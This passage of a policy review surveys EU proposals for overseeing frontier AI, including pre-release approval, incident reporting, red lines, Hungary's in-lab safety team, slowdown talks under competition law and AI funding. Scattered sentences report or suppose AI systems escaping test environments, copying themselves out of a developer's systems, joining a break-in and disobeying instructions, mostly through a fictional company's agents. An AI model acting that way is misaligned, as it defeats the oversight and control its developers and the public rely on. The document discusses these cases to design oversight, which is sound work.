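Farrell also wants a future revision of the AI Act to require official approval before a company can release a GPAI model with systemic risk. EU law rarely leaves the decision to sell a medicine, an aircraft or a medical device to the company alone. The AI Act requires checks before a company can sell certain high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, but it lets the developer of a far more capable model decide when that model is safe enough to release.

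Farrell points to April 2026, when the public's safety depended on which company had built a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Within days, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Farrell considers similarly capable, with far fewer restrictions on access.

The comparison with medicines is limited because regulators can require drug trials that measure whether patients recover, while researchers still disagree about what many AI safety tests measure. Approval would also require staff. If 15 providers each released three models a year, the AI Office would have to make 45 decisions, almost one a week. Providers might release their models later in Europe than elsewhere, and an approval based on weak tests could give customers false confidence.

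Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers, and would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Requiring the Office's approval only for models that reach a high risk tier would be more realistic for now. The Office would first have to set that tier itself, because companies could otherwise avoid approval by setting theirs higher.

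### Serious incidents

Some groups concentrate on what should happen when safeguards fail. In December 2025, more than 140 people met in London for the seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. In a closed session, 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from frontier AI companies, governments and national safety institutes, discussed serious incidents. The Future Society, the non-profit that led the work on the conference's agenda, presents ideas that won notable support there, but not consensus, in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

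The experts first disagreed about what an incident is. Suppose an agent built on V3, a model from the fictional company Velda, leaves its test environment, and an engineer disconnects it before it reaches anyone else's computers. Some definitions would exclude this case because they require actual damage. Others include near misses because the next agent may get further. Definitions also differ on whether to include deliberate misuse, such as deepfake fraud, and gradual harms without a single cause, such as widespread job losses.

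The Future Society recommends defining incidents broadly but requiring companies to report only the severe ones. Companies could report near misses voluntarily, which would give officials early warnings without overwhelming them with minor cases. The voluntary part is the weak point, because a company has little reason to tell an office that can fine it about an embarrassing near miss. Aviation authorities often deal with this problem by promising not to punish people who report their own honest mistakes. The AI Office could make a similar promise for near misses that don't involve recklessness.

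Officials now often learn of incidents from journalists, social media or lawsuits, so The Future Society also asks for national incident databases, monitoring after release and stronger whistleblower protection. It wants that protection to cover warnings about harm that has not happened yet, and the law to void confidentiality agreements that stop employees from giving such warnings to the authorities.

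The Future Society acknowledges that incident reporting without enforcement only documents incidents faster. The RubyGems case supports this, because OpenAI failed to file the required report while the Commission could not yet impose fines.

Victims have a further problem, because several companies may have contributed to the same harm. Suppose Velda supplies a model, a second company adapts it, and a third runs an agent on it that deletes a customer's records. Each can blame the others, and confidentiality clauses may keep any of them from seeing all the evidence. The Future Society wants legislators to set minimum duties for each role and to consider strict liability for some serious incidents, which means a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Strict liability would help the customer, but legislators would still have to decide which of the three companies pays. Making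 the company closest to the customer liable could ruin a small firm for a fault in Velda's model.

In a study for the Jacques Delors Institute, a French think tank, Barichella (2026) asks for "kill switches" that can disable a system at once, quick ways to report problems to developers, and human oversight throughout a model's life. He cites engineers' reports of models that disobeyed instructions. CRiP, a club of IT managers, commissioned the study, which draws on 460 survey responses and 12 interviews. Such a survey can show how organisations experience AI, but not whether a kill switch works. A provider's switch also would not disable downloaded copies of a model.

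### Red lines

Some dangers are too serious for governments to wait for incidents and learn from them. In September 2025, The Future Society helped present the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. A red line would forbid a use or behaviour of AI everywhere, whatever the benefits. The Future Society sees incident reports as evidence that could help governments define, adjust and enforce such limits.

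A common limit would prevent a company from changing its own risk tiers under the Code of Practice to get a model released. It would also help companies hold back, because their competitors would have to do the same.

The difficulty is telling when a model has broken a rule. Testers can observe whether a model has copied itself to another computer without permission, but a rule that no model may substantially help a beginner make a virus requires them to measure whether the help is substantial. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners was too small to do this reliably. Governments would also have to verify that rival states obeyed the rules. They could start with rules about behaviours that testers can observe, and leave limits on how much a model may help an attacker until the tests improve.

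Participants in London also disagreed about whether governments should act on foreseeable dangers or only after incidents. Waiting for evidence avoids rules against imaginary problems, but with an engineered epidemic, the first clear evidence of the danger could be the epidemic itself.

### A preparedness report on the Draghi model

RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations want von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They model the proposal on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. A similarly prominent person would lead a team free to reach its own conclusions. The team would finish within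 months and present its report to the European Council.

Think tanks and campaign groups base their case for urgency partly on three trends. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, the amount of training data about 3.6-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Gains in computation and efficiency multiply, so their combined effect has been roughly that of using 15 times as much computation each year. If both growth rates halved, the combined effect would still be almost fourfold a year. These trends don't establish that AGI will follow, because a model can keep improving at mathematics and still fail at long, poorly defined tasks.

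RAND Europe proposes a report rather than a list of measures because Europe could make expensive mistakes, either by investing too early in the wrong technology or by failing to secure access to models it needs. The report would have to establish which capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control. It would also cover job losses, new security threats and international rules.

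A paper published in May 2026 under almost the same title is the same report without the executive summary, so it adds no independent support. The researchers reviewed about 300 publications, looking for obstacles that would make AGI implausible soon. They considered only work published in English no later than November 2025. RAND Europe acknowledges that some critics regard the investment boom as a bubble built on hype, but notes that AGI could still arrive after a bubble burst, much as the internet changed society after the dot-com crash.

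Another objection is that a new prestigious report could go largely unimplemented, as Draghi's has. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025), Europe had carried out only 11% of his nearly 400 recommendations by November 2025. Leaders could also use the new report as an excuse to postpone decisions until it appears. It would be more useful if the Commission and governments promised in advance to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.

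The two organisations started the work themselves and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The Centre for Future Generations does not accept governments, companies or political parties as its main funders. This protects it from some commercial pressure, though philanthropists also choose which problems to fund.

The closest official equivalent so far is a roadmap that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) reports that he delivered it four months early because AI was advancing so fast. The roadmap has ten initiatives and covers hospitals, factories, farms, defence and computing capacity, but it is mainly a plan for using AI, not for a possible transition to AGI. It does not bind the Commission, which will review progress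 in March 2027.

### Measures for five possible futures

The Centre for Future Generations has also tried to find measures that make sense however AI develops. It uses five scenarios:

- Plateau: progress slows, and open models spread.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
- Diplomacy: an incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation.
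- Takeoff: AI systems automate their own improvement.

Its evaluators started with more than 40 measures, kept 20 that did well in all five futures, and rated six as very urgent. Three concern capacity: a single European capital market, special zones for data centres, and near-industry pay for AI experts in government. The other three concern safety: AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety.

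Rating measures against several possible futures suits a subject on which forecasters disagree so much. For example, a government will need good evaluators whether AI progress slows down or speeds up. But the ratings are judgements, and a measure that works in the five imagined futures may fail in a different one.

The Centre also weakens its own case when it warns that the 20 measures work as a system and governments should not pick among them. It considers the capital market reform politically unlikely, so the plan is fragile if all of it depends on that reform. Safety research and better pay for experts would still be useful without the reform, so governments have good reason to ignore the warning and start with those.

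In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations also supported a well-funded non-profit laboratory to develop more reliable models, free from commercial pressure to release them early. It set five conditions: a clear mission, effective sharing of resources, strong security, capable leadership and quick decisions. The proposal came closer to reality on 2 December 2026, when seven countries launched a non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory's first plans concern models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, whereas the Centre wanted the mission to centre on models that people can understand and control. The founders also want open science, which could conflict with the Centre's condition that the laboratory protect sensitive research.

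### Access to other countries' models

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) calls for €100 billion of European money for data centres, but concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. The group behind it considers a European frontier project possible but extremely expensive. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited the strategy. Members include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions, and industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto.

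The strategy also addresses AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and loss of control. Tech.eu reports that the group wants governments to include such threats in their crisis plans. This is one of its cheaper demands, and it would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because current models can already help attackers. Its computing plans are much more expensive. According to trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*, Schnitzer puts the cost of the necessary data centres at around €1.3 trillion and their extra power needs at 45 gigawatts by 2030. That is the output of about 45 large nuclear reactors.

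The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, regards dependence on a superpower as the riskier choice, warning that the United States or China could use access to AI to extract concessions. Its paper *Capability club* recommends that the EU form a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan to share the cost of developing frontier AI. ECFR admits that catching up is probably too expensive for any one of these countries. The club therefore makes most sense if its members find a cheaper approach to AI, but there is no guarantee that they will.

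The fictional scenario *Europe 2031* makes a more dramatic case for access. In it, Europe falls behind in AI and by 2031 has to choose between American protection, dependence on China and irrelevance. A co-author writes in Semafor's *View* that he worked on it with tech policy thinkers and investors. Omni's *Fiktiva scenariot ”Europe 2031” sprids i Bryssel* reports that members of the European Parliament have discussed it widely, although the think tank behind it is little known.

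In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike shares the frustration with slow EU policy but objects that the Europe 2031 scenario considers only what happens if Europe fails to prepare for a real danger. It leaves out what happens if Europe spends billions, deepens its dependence on American cloud companies and relaxes democratic norms for a danger that never comes. The scenario also depends on a chain of assumptions about technology, economics and politics, all of which have to hold.

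The objection weakens the case for expensive measures much more than for cheap ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building programme costs €100 billion and would prevent €500 billion in losses if AGI arrived by 2035. It pays off only if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%. A €1 billion programme of testing and crisis planning that would prevent €50 billion in losses in the same scenario pays off if the chance is above 2%. People who disagree strongly about how likely AGI is by 2035 could therefore still agree on the second programme.

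### Simpler rules

The Tony Blair Institute wants the EU to make its digital laws less burdensome. In November 2025, two days before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, it asked the EU to use the package to simplify reporting, harmonise enforcement and streamline rules across countries. It argued that the current precautionary approach discourages risky innovation, and cited the AI Act as an example. It also wants Europe, including Britain, to hold at least 10% of the world's computing capacity.

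The Tony Blair Institute points out that the United States has produced more than 240 technology firms worth over $10 billion, compared with 14 in Europe. It also notes that Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google are all older than many of the European rules that critics blame, and that the Commission was already worried about falling behind in 1993, which weakens the case for blaming regulation. Expensive energy and scarce capital, which the institute also describes, probably explain more of the gap. Its main recommendations don't include abolishing the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, and those duties would do little to explain why an ordinary start-up struggles to grow.

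Larry Ellison has been one of the institute's largest donors, and Oracle, the software and cloud company he co-founded, could profit from more data centres. This is a reason to look for independent evidence on how much computing capacity Europe needs, though it doesn't make the institute's arguments wrong.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation is close to Germany's liberal party and receives most of its money from the German state. Its paper *Competitiveness the European Way* finds that EU investment and legislation are advancing, but that coordination and the use of AI by small and medium-sized companies lag behind. The foundation argues that more computing capacity will not be enough if these companies cannot use it. The paper focuses on the spread of AI through the economy, so it offers little guidance on supervising frontier models.

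Martens's warning about the cost of catching up came from Bruegel, an economic think tank whose members include governments and large companies. It is an argument against spending public money on the AI race, not against safety rules.

Simplification can also remove useful protection. Agence Europe summarises a study whose author praises the AI Act's requirements for transparency and automatic logs, and warns that the Omnibus could weaken some of these safeguards. Logs cost money to keep, but after an incident they may be the only way to learn what an AI system did. Letting companies file one report under several laws would be safer than reducing what they must record.

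### Rights, and who gets to decide

In November 2025, EDRi, a Brussels network of digital rights groups, and more than 100 other organisations urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. They feared that simplification would become deregulation, and that people would lose protections Parliament and governments had spent years negotiating. Supporters of the Omnibus could reply that authorities cannot properly enforce duties without technical standards. That was a fair reason for a delay, but the delay also leaves people without those protections for longer.

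The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up and funds, concluded in its 2024 report *Under the Radar?* that tests of models are useful but cannot establish on their own whether a model is safe for people in real conditions. For example, a model can pass a general test for bias and still treat job applicants unfairly once an employer connects it to a particular database. These limits are a reason to continue monitoring after release and to give affected people a say. But the AI Office would then have to follow thousands of products instead of a few dozen models, and national authorities supervise most of those products.

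Corporate Europe Observatory's criticism of the separate workshops for model providers applies beyond the Code, because companies that attend more meetings can influence which problems officials consider practical. Officials could publish the companies' written comments, with genuine trade secrets removed, and give other groups the same opportunity to reply.

In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the citizens' movement Eumans objects that a few companies and two governments largely decide how AI develops. It welcomes the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development, but notes that he wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Eumans also cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. He had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he feared that competitive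 pressure would lead teams to skip steps.

More public participation would not by itself slow that race, because European citizens have little control over American or Chinese companies, but it could affect how Europe spends its own money and writes its own laws. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* leaves out the distribution of AI's gains, its effects on public debate and the health of democracy, though it calls these questions important and urgent. Experts on computing and security can reasonably limit their work this way, but a government that adopted only their plan would neglect the questions that rights groups care about most.

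### What became of the proposals

Several of these demands are now policy, at least in part, but this does not show that the organisations caused the change. Some decisions came before the demand, and others had many supporters. No known document attributes any of these outcomes to the group that asked for it.

| Proposal | Who made it | Status in early December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
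| At least 160 supervisors by 2030 | Pour Demain | Partly adopted | The AI Office is growing, but the Commission has not committed itself to this number. |
| Combining British testing experience with EU powers | Farrell | Partly adopted | Von der Leyen promised joint work on evaluation with Britain, Canada and others. |
| Official approval before release | Farrell | Not adopted | Providers still decide whether to release a model. |
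| Mandatory reports of severe incidents | The Future Society | Adopted | The duty for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, before the London meeting. |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | The Future Society | Partly adopted | The AI Office has an anonymous channel, which the Code's drafters had also recommended. |
| Strict liability for some serious incidents | The Future Society | Not adopted | The Commission had already given up its milder proposal on AI liability. |
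| Common red lines for frontier models | The Future Society | Not adopted in the Code | Each provider defines its own risk tiers. |
| AGI Preparedness Report | RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations | Not adopted | The Commission has announced no such report, and Snabe's roadmap covers industrial AI. |
| Non-profit laboratory for reliable frontier AI | Centre for Future Generations | Partly adopted | Seven countries launched a laboratory with a broader scientific mission. |
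| 15% of world computing capacity by 2030 | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Partly adopted | Snabe's roadmap has the same target, but it does not bind the Commission. The Expert Forum had suggested it earlier. |
| Simpler digital rules through the Omnibus | Tony Blair Institute | Partly adopted | The EU delayed high-risk duties and centralised some supervision, but kept the duties for frontier models. |
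| No reopening of the AI Act | EDRi and others | Not adopted | Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026. |

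## What EU governments and leaders propose

The EU's heads of state or government rarely discussed digital technology before 2026, and several of those who commented on the AI Act wanted to limit its application. CursDeGuvernare (2026), a Romanian news site relaying Politico, reports that Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called in June 2025 for a pause in applying an important part of the rules, and that German chancellor Friedrich Merz made a last-minute attempt in April 2026 to get an exemption for industrial uses.

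Some of the pressure to discuss AI more broadly came from Parliament. At the end of June 2026, dozens of its members, led by the Dutch Green Reinier van Lanschot, asked European Council president António Costa to call a special summit on AI as soon as possible. The Expert Forum's report supported them in July, calling sustained attention at the highest level a precondition for its other recommendations. Washington also cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June, which made Europeans nervous about depending on American technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Costa put AI on the agenda of the leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November.

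### What the meetings decided

In his invitation letter, reported by Interfax-Ukraine, Costa divided the Dublin discussion into two parts. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, would introduce the part on competitiveness and "AI sovereignty". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's neural networks, would introduce the part on society, safety and trust.

The leaders agreed only on when to discuss AI again. The Brussels Times reports that they will do so on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium, and that AI's effects on society will be the main theme of a social summit later that year. The February meeting may also cover competitiveness and defence, which Fakti.bg's *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal* gives as the topics of a meeting planned for early that month.

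The lack of larger decisions was no surprise. On its *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* page, the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU had described the meeting as an occasion for open discussion and strategic reflection.

Hinton warned the leaders about "runaway AI" and urged Europe to initiate global rules, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the discussion had turned to how to control new frontier models, with a comparison to medicines, which companies test intensively before anyone can use them. She called the AI Act "not perfect" but did not promise to add official approval before release. Mensch, whose company would be among the first to benefit from more funding, told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, money and coordination.

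The preparatory note for the meeting covered harms beyond the four that the Code of Practice requires companies to address, including discrimination, loss of privacy, and disinformation in elections (Infocom, 2026). The note itself creates no duties for companies.

The EU's digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* calls the flaws theoretical.

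The calls came from individual ministers, although that headline suggests a common position. Hungary wanted the EU to promote an international agreement, and France wanted Europe to help create a framework for AI safety. Poland's representative asked for more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, while Germany's minister stressed the need to catch up with the leading developers. Neither UA.News nor Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which has the fullest account of the remarks, reports a joint decision.

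### A safety team inside the laboratories

Hungary's proposals are the most far-reaching that any EU government has made on frontier AI. It published them in October as an informal discussion paper, which has no legal force. Press accounts describe three elements:

- A Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts would take part in the development and testing of the most advanced models and assess their risks.
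- Independent evaluators, vetted in advance and with security clearance, would help to prevent incidents. They would probably be the members of this team.
- National contact points would form a network for cases in which a provider loses control of a model.

The accounts differ on how much power the experts would have. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* and Newsbomb, which both rely on Politico, mention evaluators but no power to stop a model. However, the Hungarian news site 444 reports that the country's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, told the news agency MTI on 1 December that the team could slow or halt the development of models it considered risky.

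A team of experts inside the laboratory would see a model much earlier than officials do now. Under the Code, the AI Office may not receive the report on a model until the day the model is released. With such a team in place, a company could not wait until its next model was finished before telling officials that an early version had tried to leave its test environment.

Velda could admit the experts voluntarily without any change in the law. The legal basis for compulsory access to unfinished models is less clear, because the Act excludes much research and testing before release, and lawyers disagree about how much that exclusion covers. Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model from the market, but it doesn't mention halting a training run. Hungary's plan would therefore need an amendment to the Act. Only the Commission can propose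 one, though the ministers can ask it to.

The amendment would also need a legal basis in the EU treaties. The obvious choice is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the internal-market article on which the AI Act is partly based. Opponents could argue that a model nobody has offered for sale is not part of any market, and that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Supporters could answer that 27 different sets of national rules for AI laboratories would obstruct the internal market. The supporters' argument is better, since the Court of Justice accepts Article 114 as a basis for preventing such obstacles when they are likely to arise.

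The Court has also accepted strong emergency powers under this article. In 2014, it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling, a way of betting on falling prices, partly because the law set precise conditions for a ban. A law that let FAST stop any model it thought "risky" would be much easier to challenge than one that named the dangerous abilities and the evidence required.

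Precise conditions would matter to companies too. If Velda rented 100,000 chips at €2 an hour each and could not use them for anything else, a two-week halt would cost it about €67 million. Velda would need a chance to respond and a quick way to challenge the halt in court. In an emergency, the team could act first and hear the company's response within days.

### Could American companies be made to accept it?

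The EU's main leverage is control over access to its market. European inspectors already visit factories abroad that make medicines for the EU, and a manufacturer that refuses them risks losing the right to sell there. The EU could similarly require that FAST was present during the development of any frontier model sold in Europe.

But this would work only for models that a company wants to sell. Velda could develop a research model in Texas and never offer it to anyone. To reach that model, the EU would have to threaten the sale of Velda's other products, which would be harder to defend as proportionate. Velda could also offer only its older models in Europe.

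US opposition is the larger obstacle. President Trump has dismissed the alarm about AI safety, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard in September. His administration has already stopped foreigners from using certain American models, so it could also forbid a company to let European officials into its laboratory. The EU could then bar the company's models from its market, but European experts would still have no access to the laboratory.

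Some companies might voluntarily accept part of the plan, such as evaluators who observe and advise. Anthropic has already committed to having outside evaluators inside the company, and Tanács pointed out that Amodei's latest essay resembles the Hungarian proposals. Tanács added that voluntary promises are not enough and that governments should take over such initiatives. Giving Europe the power to halt a training run in the United States is unrealistic without an agreement with Washington.

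FAST would also need 30 experts to place three at each of ten providers, equal to about three-quarters of the staff in the AI Office's current safety unit. Unless the EU hired more people, FAST would take testers away from models already on sale.

The network of contact points is much easier to create. Governments could agree on it without a new law, and the EU already has a similar network for coordinating responses to large cyberattacks. If V4 escaped on a Saturday and reached servers in four countries, Velda would know whom to call in each.

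It would still depend on governments doing their part, and their record with the AI Act is poor. According to the Armenian news site Mitk, 16 of the 27 member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating a national authority to enforce the Act. Ten had made only a provisional choice, and six, including Hungary, had made none. These authorities mainly oversee AI systems, so the delay doesn't weaken the AI Office's powers over models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to begin formal proceedings against the late governments.

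### A plan for serious incidents

Finland and Estonia asked in a letter for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents, and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks. Politico reported on the letter the day before the Dublin meeting. Unlike Hungary's minister, the two countries did not propose a power to stop development, at least in the parts of the letter that Calea Europeană relays.

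Those parts also don't explain how the response would work. The Code of Practice requires companies to report incidents but doesn't set out what governments do next. If V4 copied itself out of Velda's systems, for example, Velda would have five days to file its first report with the AI Office. A response plan would have to cover the first hours. It could specify who warns the other countries, who may order a server disconnected, and which experts help a small town whose water company is affected.

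Much of the plan could build on existing arrangements for cyberattacks, but an escaped agent may require different expertise. While investigators of an ordinary break-in look for the attacker, those handling an escape also need the developer's logs and someone who can predict what the model will try next. The plan could require providers to supply both immediately.

Independent evaluation capacity mostly requires money and staff, so the EU can build it without anyone's permission. The Commission already intends to support it in 2027. American opposition would be a problem only if European testers wanted to examine an American model before its release, because the AI Office can demand access to models already on the EU market.

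Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants a central EU authority to oversee AI, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. The Commission had just criticised Estonia for its delay in setting up national supervision. A central authority would spare small countries from having to find scarce specialists. But it would need new legislation and would be further from the employers, schools and hospitals that use AI.

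Finland and Estonia want investment in European frontier models, both for the economy and as a foundation for Europe's influence. They believe that Europe "can still compete" at the frontier, and they don't treat safety as a reason to build less.

### Talks about slowing down

Von der Leyen has suggested that the leading developers slow down together. In her annual speech to Parliament on 16 September, she said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She was particularly concerned about models that help build their successors and the hacking abilities of models now in development.

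The Reuters report in Business Standard says she backed calls for a "pause", but "pacing" can mean something milder. Amodei had asked companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly. They could do this without stopping all work, by testing for longer or waiting for safeguards before the next training run.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing how to coordinate on safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that companies already have enough incentive and responsibility to develop AI safely.

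A company that slows down alone may lose customers without reducing the danger, because a competitor takes its place. An agreement between companies solves this problem, but competition law exists partly to prevent companies from agreeing to compete less. In the EU, Article 101 TFEU (not Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers fines) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment".

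Slowing frontier AI almost by definition limits technical development. Huijts, a competition lawyer, distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He thinks carefully structured discussions on common safety standards may be possible, as long as they don't prevent other companies from entering the market or growing.

Two older decisions illustrate the difference. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 1999, it allowed most of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient models. That agreement also restricted competition, but it saved electricity and buyers' money.

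The Commission allowed it under the third paragraph of Article 101, which exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no restriction that isn't indispensable, and leave substantial competition in place. The companies have to prove all four. For agreements between Velda and its competitors, the likely results are:

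| What they agree | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| To use a common test of whether an agent can escape, which any developer may adopt | Lawful | Each company still decides what to develop and when to sell it. |
| To pause any model that can carry out 40-hour cyberattacks until outsiders have checked its safeguards | Unlawful unless exempted | It restricts development, but only where there is a specific danger. |
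| To release no new models for a year | Unlawful | It also stops harmless models and protects whoever is ahead. |

The second agreement is more difficult to justify. Fewer cyberattacks would benefit everyone, including Velda's customers, which helps with the condition on consumers. Proving that the pause is indispensable is harder, because a critic could say that better filters would be enough. Experts also disagree widely about the probability of the worst outcomes, so the companies could not calculate the benefit simply by multiplying the probability of harm by its size.

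A slowdown agreement works better if every leading developer joins, but it then carries a greater legal risk of failing the condition on remaining competition. If Meta stays out, competition clearly survives, but Meta may overtake the companies that slow down. The agreement would be easier to defend if the companies could still compete on price, reliability and the cost of running their models.

Von der Leyen's encouragement would not protect the companies, because official approval doesn't excuse a breach of Article 101, though a law that left them no choice would. The Commission enforces competition law as well as the AI Act, so it could give guidance in advance or formally declare, in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to a particular agreement. It could also attend the talks and keep prices, customers and release dates off the agenda.

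Even with the Commission's help, the companies would have to comply with American competition law, which the EU cannot waive. The main objection in Washington is that slowing down could give China an advantage, according to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). This is a serious objection to an agreement that covers only American companies, but a much weaker one to shared safety tests, which need not delay anyone by much. The talks are therefore more likely to produce common tests than a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

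### The money for European AI

Investment has more support among the leaders than any of the safety proposals, though they disagree about who should pay. Von der Leyen said at least €500 billion is needed. The money is to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, according to finanzen.at's *Von der Leyen* (2026). Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Le Monde, reports that most of it is not yet secured.

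The budget cannot come close to covering this sum. On 21 November, Costa proposed about €1,582 billion for 2028 to 2034. Competitiveness, security and defence together would get 27.7%, roughly €438 billion, which AI would have to share with other uses, including weapons and other industries. Leaders failed to agree even on this budget at their summit on 26 November, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). Some governments wanted further cuts, but most opposed them.

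Von der Leyen had told reporters in Dublin that she would present an "ambitious" proposal for financing technological sovereignty at that summit, according to AFP's report on Boursorama. Prompt Media's account of the summit doesn't mention such a proposal.

The dispute already affects the AI Gigafactories. Mitk reports that in late October the body running the €30 billion project postponed the deadline for consortia to express interest for the second time. It wanted to give member states time to complete their national budgets and commit money. If governments cannot finance their part of these seven sites on time, the larger €500 billion plan looks doubtful.

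The US cannot veto European spending, but Europe would still buy much of the equipment from American companies. The preparatory note for Dublin listed dependence on foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services, computing capacity and advanced models. French president Emmanuel Macron wants European companies to get "their first big contracts" at home. This would help Mistral but would not replace American chips.

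The US government has more influence over one proposed source of income in Costa's budget, an annual contribution of 3% of large digital companies' net turnover from activities such as online advertising, according to Libnanews' *European Council*. Many of those companies are American, and Trump threatened serious consequences when the EU fined Google in July. The contribution would need a separate law. Costa hopes for agreement on it in 2027, so governments that fear retaliation will have time to weaken it.

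Using AI costs less than building it. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. Other countries could narrow that gap with existing models, though they would then depend even more on the models' suppliers. In September, she argued that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to Europe's independence. Finland and Estonia's letter is closer to her 2025 position.

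### Rules beyond Europe

Costa wants to use the EU's experience with the AI Act to influence international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Tanács wants a formal agreement. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told reporters on 1 December that she disagreed with some parts of the world that regard AI safety as their own business and not Europe's.

A European initiative on AI governance would have to compete with Chinese and US-led alternatives for other governments' support. In July, representatives of more than two dozen states met in Shanghai and agreed that China should take a leading role in guiding AI's development, CursDeGuvernare reports. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to set standards for testing models.

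Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has argued that Europe already helps set global standards because international companies take its rules into account (Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). This is plausible for documentation and testing, since a company that has evaluated a model for Europe has little reason not to use the results elsewhere, but less so for models that companies never sell in Europe.

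Von der Leyen has proposed expanding CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, into a wider alliance that would cover AI, according to Help Net Security. The EU, Canada and Britain could agree on common tests and warn one another about dangerous models, regardless of the US position.

An agreement to limit AI development would require inspectors to visit data centres and check that nobody is secretly training a larger model. Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Europe could write such an agreement and persuade dozens of countries to sign it, but without American consent, inspectors could not visit the data centres where most of the training happens.
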